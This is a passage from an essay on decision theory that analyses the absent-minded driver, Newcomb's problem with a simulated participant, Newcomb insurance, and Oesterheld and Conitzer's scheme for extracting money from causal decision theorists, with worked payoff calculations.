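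Suppose he controls only what he does here, and takes it as given that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If he is at X, continuing leads to Y, which is then worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. His options are worth:

Continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Neither option is better, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) resolve the problem this way in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. They accept that he thinks about different things at the start and on the road, but deny that the two lines of thought conflict.

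Suppose instead that he varies both acts together, and keeps his probability of 0.6 for being at X. The value of continuing with probability p is then:

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, so he seems to gain 0.2 by changing his plan. This is the paradox Piccione and Rubinstein saw. But a driver who continues only a third of the time averages 1 per trip, which is less than 4/3.

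The calculation goes wrong because 0.6 is the right probability of being at X only for a driver who continues two thirds of the time. If he continues one third of the time, three quarters of the intersections he sees are X, and he reaches the exit worth 4 only a third of the time.

### Matching the beliefs to the node

Letting the driver's belief change with p does not solve the problem by itself. A commenter on a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* tries this and finds that the best p is about 0.53. The commenter explains that this is wrong because the calculation counts a trip past both intersections twice, although the driver receives its payoff only once.

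One can avoid the double counting by dividing each trip's weight equally among the intersections it reaches. Grove and Halpern found (in Piccione and Rubinstein's account) that the driver's expected payoff at an intersection is then the same as it was at the start. But this way of counting gives the wrong answer if he varies only the act in front of him. The stable or best probabilities of continuing are:

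| | Count every intersection | Count every trip once |
|---|---|---|
| Vary only the act here | 2/3 | 0.74 |
| Vary both acts together | 0.53 | 2/3 |

A causal decision theorist belongs in the top row, because his act here does not cause his act at the other intersection. An evidential decision theorist belongs in the bottom row if he takes his act here as a sign of what he does there. Both can arrive at 2/3, but they need different beliefs about where they are. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) mentions research on which pairings of a decision theory with a way of forming beliefs protect an agent from losing money.

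Piccione and Rubinstein do not accept that Aumann and colleagues have found the only correct approach. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing his act here is no evidence of what he does at the other intersection, where his circumstances are identical. They are right that the story does not settle what he controls. Still, a modeller can calculate the average payoff under each answer. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a driver who assumes that any new strategy will apply from here onwards. The only strategy he would not want to revise is exiting with probability 5/9. It averages 1.19 per trip, so he too does worse than if he had kept to his original plan.

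Drawing two independent decision nodes causes a different problem. Itzhak Gilboa treats the driver as two agents, either of whom may come first. If one always exits and the other always continues, their average payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who continues is at X and the one who exits is at Y. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver cannot achieve this. An unattainable payoff is as clear a sign of wrong placement as the $991,000 path in Newcomb's problem.

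There are two ways to draw the problem without this path. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) uses one decision node for the driver's strategy, with arrows to a chance node for each intersection. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) keeps a decision node at each intersection but connects both to a single decision rule.

A single node for the policy passes this test, as does an early decision that the driver carries out without reconsidering. A node for each act also passes with the right beliefs, but checking each act separately may not find a good plan. According to *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), any plan that is best at the start also survives reconsideration on the road. But some bad plans survive too. If the payoffs are changed to 1 for exiting at X, 0 for exiting at Y and 4 for continuing past both, a driver who always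 exits gets 1. He knows he must be at X, and that if he continued he would exit at Y and get 0, so he sees no reason to change, although always continuing would get him 4.

### A participant who may be a simulation

The driver does not know which of two intersections he is at. Neal describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent does not know whether the boxes have been filled.

Neal thinks a predictor could be right about people 99.99% of the time only by simulating their thoughts in detail. He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulation is also conscious and has the same thoughts as the person in the room, so when you deliberate about the boxes, you cannot tell which of the two you are.

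If you are the real participant, the boxes are ready, and taking only one costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so taking one box gets the real participant $1,000,000 more. With a probability of one half for each, CDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Under CDT, the margin does not depend on what the other version of you does or on the predictor's accuracy. Under EDT, the margin is $999,000 times the accuracy, which is about twice the CDT margin when the predictor is nearly perfect. Neal explains the difference by noting that there are two of you. CDT counts what one of you brings about, while EDT also counts the benefit of the other probably making the same choice.

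One-boxing is better under CDT if you assign a probability above 1 in 1,001 to being the simulation.

The result does depend on several other assumptions:

- The simulation has to care about the real participant. If it cares only about itself, it gains nothing by one-boxing, and CDT recommends two-boxing. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who might be the real participant.
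- The simulation has to be conscious. If it isn't, you know that you are not it.
- It has to be good enough that you can't detect it. Otherwise you should one-box on noticing that you are simulated and two-box if you are real, and the predictor will often be wrong.

One could also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the participant is supposed to know that the boxes are ready. Neal accepts that the problem's description might exclude such cases. He thinks that if it does, nearly perfect prediction of people is not possible within the problem.

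You and the simulation make separate choices. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and finds that choosing at random can then be best. Suppose you and all three simulations independently take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. One simulation taking both boxes doesn't change the majority, so you are almost as likely to get the million as if you always took one box, and you occasionally collect the extra $1,000. The average gain over always taking one box is about eight cents.

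In this test, the predictor scans you and then runs a simulation whose choice determines what goes into the box. A model with only a late decision node fails because it assumes that the choice comes after the boxes are filled. Removing every decision node after the scan also fails, because it removes the simulation's choice. Spohn's early decision gives the right advice to someone who made one, but it is not needed here. FDT also recommends one-boxing, and Neal argues that it is superfluous when CDT already does. None of this supports one-boxing if the predictor relies on schooling and blood pressure, because there is then no simulation that you could be.

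### Newcomb insurance

An agent who makes several choices can also reveal a bad placement by working against herself. Ahmed devised a problem of this kind called Newcomb insurance, which Neal analyses at length. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent has to bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

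| Plan | Forecast of one-boxing | Forecast of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If she treats the whole plan as one decision, CDT rules out every plan that includes betting "right", because each pays $50 less than another plan, whatever the forecast was. Taking one box and betting "right" pays less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" pays less than taking one and betting "wrong".

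But suppose the predictor is 80% accurate. Once a causal decision theorist has chosen her boxes, the bet on "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, and the bet on "wrong" is worth −$5. CDT and EDT agree that she should now bet "right", so she ends up following a plan that she had ruled out.

Ahmed wants to answer a complaint that two-boxers make about one-boxers, that they could have had $1,000 more whatever was in the box. In Newcomb insurance, the same complaint applies to a causal decision theorist, about $50. It also applies to an evidential decision theorist, as Ahmed acknowledges, since she takes one box and bets "right". But her plan is worth 0.8 × $125 − 0.2 × $75 = $85 to her at the start, compared with $75 for the next best, and EDT at least gives her no reason to change it when the time comes to bet.

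Under CDT, the result depends on how she treats the second choice when she is at the first node. Let p be her probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. A sophisticated chooser, who treats her later bet as something to predict, knows that she will bet "right". One box is then worth 200p − 75 and both boxes are worth 25, so she takes one box if p is above 0.5. As she becomes more confident that she will take one box, p rises, which gives her more reason to take it. If p starts below 0.5, it falls as she becomes more confident that she will take both, which strengthens her reason to take both.

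A naive chooser expects to bet "wrong". Taking one box is then worth $75 and taking both is worth 200p − 25 dollars, so she takes both if p is above 0.5. But as she settles on taking both, p falls towards 0.2, and taking both is then worth only $15. So she switches to one box, but then p rises towards 0.8 and taking both is worth $135. Whenever she has almost made a choice, she prefers the other one.

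Neal concludes that nobody could set up this problem with an ordinary predictor. He imagines a display showing "1" or "2", a button that switches between them, and a hidden timer that makes the current number final. The naive chooser keeps pressing the button. While the display shows "1", she presses less often when p is below 0.5 and more often when p is above 0.5, which keeps p close to 0.5. Her choice when the timer stops is effectively random. If it is also independent of the forecast, a forecast equally likely to be either number will match it half the time. The problem requires a predictor who is right more than 75% of the time, so the description is contradictory.

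Only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could predict where the display would stop, so she might be the simulation, which changes the expected payoffs. Suppose the other version of her takes one box and bets "right". If she averages over being real and being simulated, doing the same is worth $125, taking one box and betting "wrong" is worth $100, and taking both and betting "wrong" is worth $50. CDT then recommends the same plan as EDT, and she will carry out the second step. Neal himself doubts that a simulation could follow the thoughts of someone so unsettled.

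Neal's argument is convincing for the naive chooser, but the sophisticated chooser does not keep switching. She follows her first leaning, and a predictor with ordinary data might well detect it. Neal doubts that a careful person would let a first impression decide, but he does not pursue the point. Ahmed's problem therefore still seems possible for people who predict their own bets.

### Paying to escape one's own choice

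In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an offer on which a causal decision theorist expects a profit but loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. They both think her predictions are 75% accurate.

Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he loses 25 cents on average by buying. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. CDT uses the probabilities he assigns before taking his own choice into account. The seller left at most one box empty, so the buyer's probabilities that each box contains money add up to at least 1. At least one of them is therefore 0.5 or more, and under CDT the expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. He buys it, and as soon as he has paid,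 he thinks the box is worth only 75 cents.

Letting him return the box for a refund minus 10 cents would turn this into a certain loss only if he does not foresee returning it. Once he has bought the box, he would rather have 90 cents back than keep it, so he returns it and is 10 cents poorer. But Ahmed points out that a buyer who foresees that he will return the box has no reason to buy it. Treating his later choice as something to predict protects such a buyer from the loss.

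Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra choice first. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He cannot commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. He pays because he knows he will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He is certain to lose 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

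The sophisticated buyer pays on Monday because he foresees what he will do on Tuesday, and given that, paying is the better choice. A naive buyer, who still values his favourite box at 50 cents or more on Monday, would keep his 20 cents and then lose 25 cents on average on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an evidential decision theorist would also pay on Monday if she expected to follow CDT the next day. So the fault lies in how CDT evaluates Tuesday's choice, not in treating that choice as part of the environment on Monday.

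A causal decision theorist may reply that different moments call for different choices. Before the scan in Newcomb's problem, she would pay to bind herself to one-boxing, and afterwards she takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this because she loses her influence over the opaque box in between. An evidential decision theorist can similarly point to the moment when she looks into transparent boxes. But no such change happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. As a check on any model with two decision nodes, the modeller should be able to say what changes between them if the agent would pay at the first node to prevent her own choice at the second.

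### Can a causal decision theorist avoid the loss?

Neal suggests that someone might extend his argument about Newcomb insurance to show that the seller's offer is also impossible, but he does not do this himself, and it would be hard to do in general. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller can profit with any accuracy above one half by putting in less money. At 55% accuracy, for instance, she could put in $2.10. The buyer would still value one of the boxes at least 5 cents above its price, and he would lose about 5.5 cents on average.

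People are often at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict its choices perfectly.

A buyer who chooses a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict would gain 50 cents on average. But a buyer who follows ordinary CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin, and the seller can empty both boxes if she sees him toss it.

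Another repair is to choose a policy for both days on Monday. Refusing both offers is 20 cents better than paying to cancel, whatever is in the boxes, so a causal decision theorist who chooses policies never pays on Monday. She still buys a box on Tuesday, because the prediction is already in the past on Monday, and so she loses money on average rather than for certain.

This version of CDT also has to specify when the agent chooses the policy. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, that the predictor scans her on Friday, and that she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy that CDT would have chosen before her first decision, she should one-box, because Thursday comes before the scan. Without the peppermint, her first decision is on Saturday, after the scan, and she should two-box. A trivial decision should not change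 the advice about Newcomb's problem, so a modeller can test a policy node by adding a trivial decision and checking whether the advice changes.

A CDT buyer can avoid the loss without moving the decision node if he works with several sets of probabilities at once and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. He buys nothing, because the box he favours is probably empty under one of the sets. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

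EDT at the late nodes passes the test, and so does FDT. An early decision that the seller detects on Sunday also passes, because deciding before then to buy a box causes the seller to leave it empty. CDT at the late nodes fails if the seller can predict the buyer better than chance. Removing Tuesday's node because Sunday's facts already determine the purchase leaves no irrational choice to criticise, but the buyer still loses his money. EDT does not pass every test of this kind. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a scenario of Conitzer's, based on a problem about memory loss, in which EDT is inconsistent over time.

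### Writing out the probabilities

A model can also fail before anyone calculates a payoff, because nothing could satisfy its description. A modeller can check for this by writing down a probability for every combination of act and forecast. On Wolpert and Benford's diagnosis, one-boxers and two-boxers would fill in the table differently. Suppose half of all agents one-box:

| Act and forecast | Predictor 99% accurate | Act independent of forecast |
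|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, as forecast | 49.5% | 25% |
| One-boxes, against the forecast | 0.5% | 25% |
| Two-boxes, against the forecast | 0.5% | 25% |
| Two-boxes, as forecast | 49.5% | 25% |

The right-hand column describes a predictor who is right half the time, and Neal replied that two-boxers don't need that column. In the middle column, the million is there 50% of the time overall, so under CDT one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000. The 99% and 1% probabilities used in EDT come from the same column.

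The table is still worth writing out, because a figure like "99% accurate" does not determine its entries. Neal discusses Levi's observation that a predictor can be right almost all the time without forecasting both acts well. If 99% of people two-box and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone, it is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer.

The table also shows that if the chance that the agent one-boxes falls from 50% to 10% and the predictor stays 99% accurate for each act, the chance of a one-boxing forecast must fall from 50% to 10.8%. She can cause this drop if her decision node is early, but if it is late, she can only learn that the forecast was probably different from what she thought. Wolpert and Benford's proof implies that a late-node model is inconsistent if it keeps the chance of that forecast at 50%.

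### An agent who defies the forecast

Now suppose the predictor has to tell the agent its forecast before she chooses. There are four rules she might follow:

| If told "one box" | If told "two boxes" | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | "One box" |
| Takes both | Takes both | "Two boxes" |
| Takes one | Takes both | Either |
| Takes both | Takes one | Neither |

The last rule caused the same problem with transparent boxes. It makes every announcement false, so a predictor that has to announce its forecasts cannot perfectly predict an agent who follows it. Following the rule does not require free will in any strong sense, because a two-line computer program could do it. Anyone who read the program would know exactly what it would do after each announcement.

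If the predictor announces "two boxes", the opaque box is empty, so an agent who defies the announcement by taking only that box gives up the $1,000 in the other. An agent who follows causal or evidential decision theory takes both boxes after either announcement, so the predictor can truthfully announce two-boxing. An infallible announced forecast leads to a contradiction only if the agent follows certain rules, such as always defying the announcement. A modeller who assumes such a forecast is therefore also assuming that the agent doesn't follow one of those rules.

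A predictor can sometimes make an accurate announcement by giving a probability. If the predictor says that the chooser will one-box with probability r, and she responds by one-boxing with probability 1 − r, the announcement is accurate when r is 0.5. But if she takes both boxes whenever r is at least 0.5 and one box otherwise, no value of r is accurate. The naive chooser in Newcomb insurance reacts similarly, but to her own forecast. When she expects to take one box she prefers both, and when she expects to take both she prefers one, so her forecast hovers around the point where she is indifferent.

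There are several ways to make the description consistent, and they support different placements:

| Change to the description | Placement it allows |
|---|---|
| The predictor keeps its forecast secret | Any of the placements |
| It forecasts how she would respond to each announcement | The policy or the algorithm |
| Nothing she hears can change her act | An earlier decision that she executes, or the environment |
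| Its forecasts can be wrong | A decision after the announcement |

MacDermott and colleagues make the second change when the boxes are transparent. The third change fits Spohn's agent, who refuses to reconsider, and the agent who has bound herself.

Removing every later decision node still leaves the contradiction. The rule allows only one branch after the determinism point, but which branch the defiant agent takes depends on the predictor's announcement. Her program is complete before the predictor speaks, so her response to each possible forecast is already fixed, but her act is not fixed until she hears one. If she only executes the program, a modeller can still leave out her decision node, but has to include the announcement as a cause of her act.
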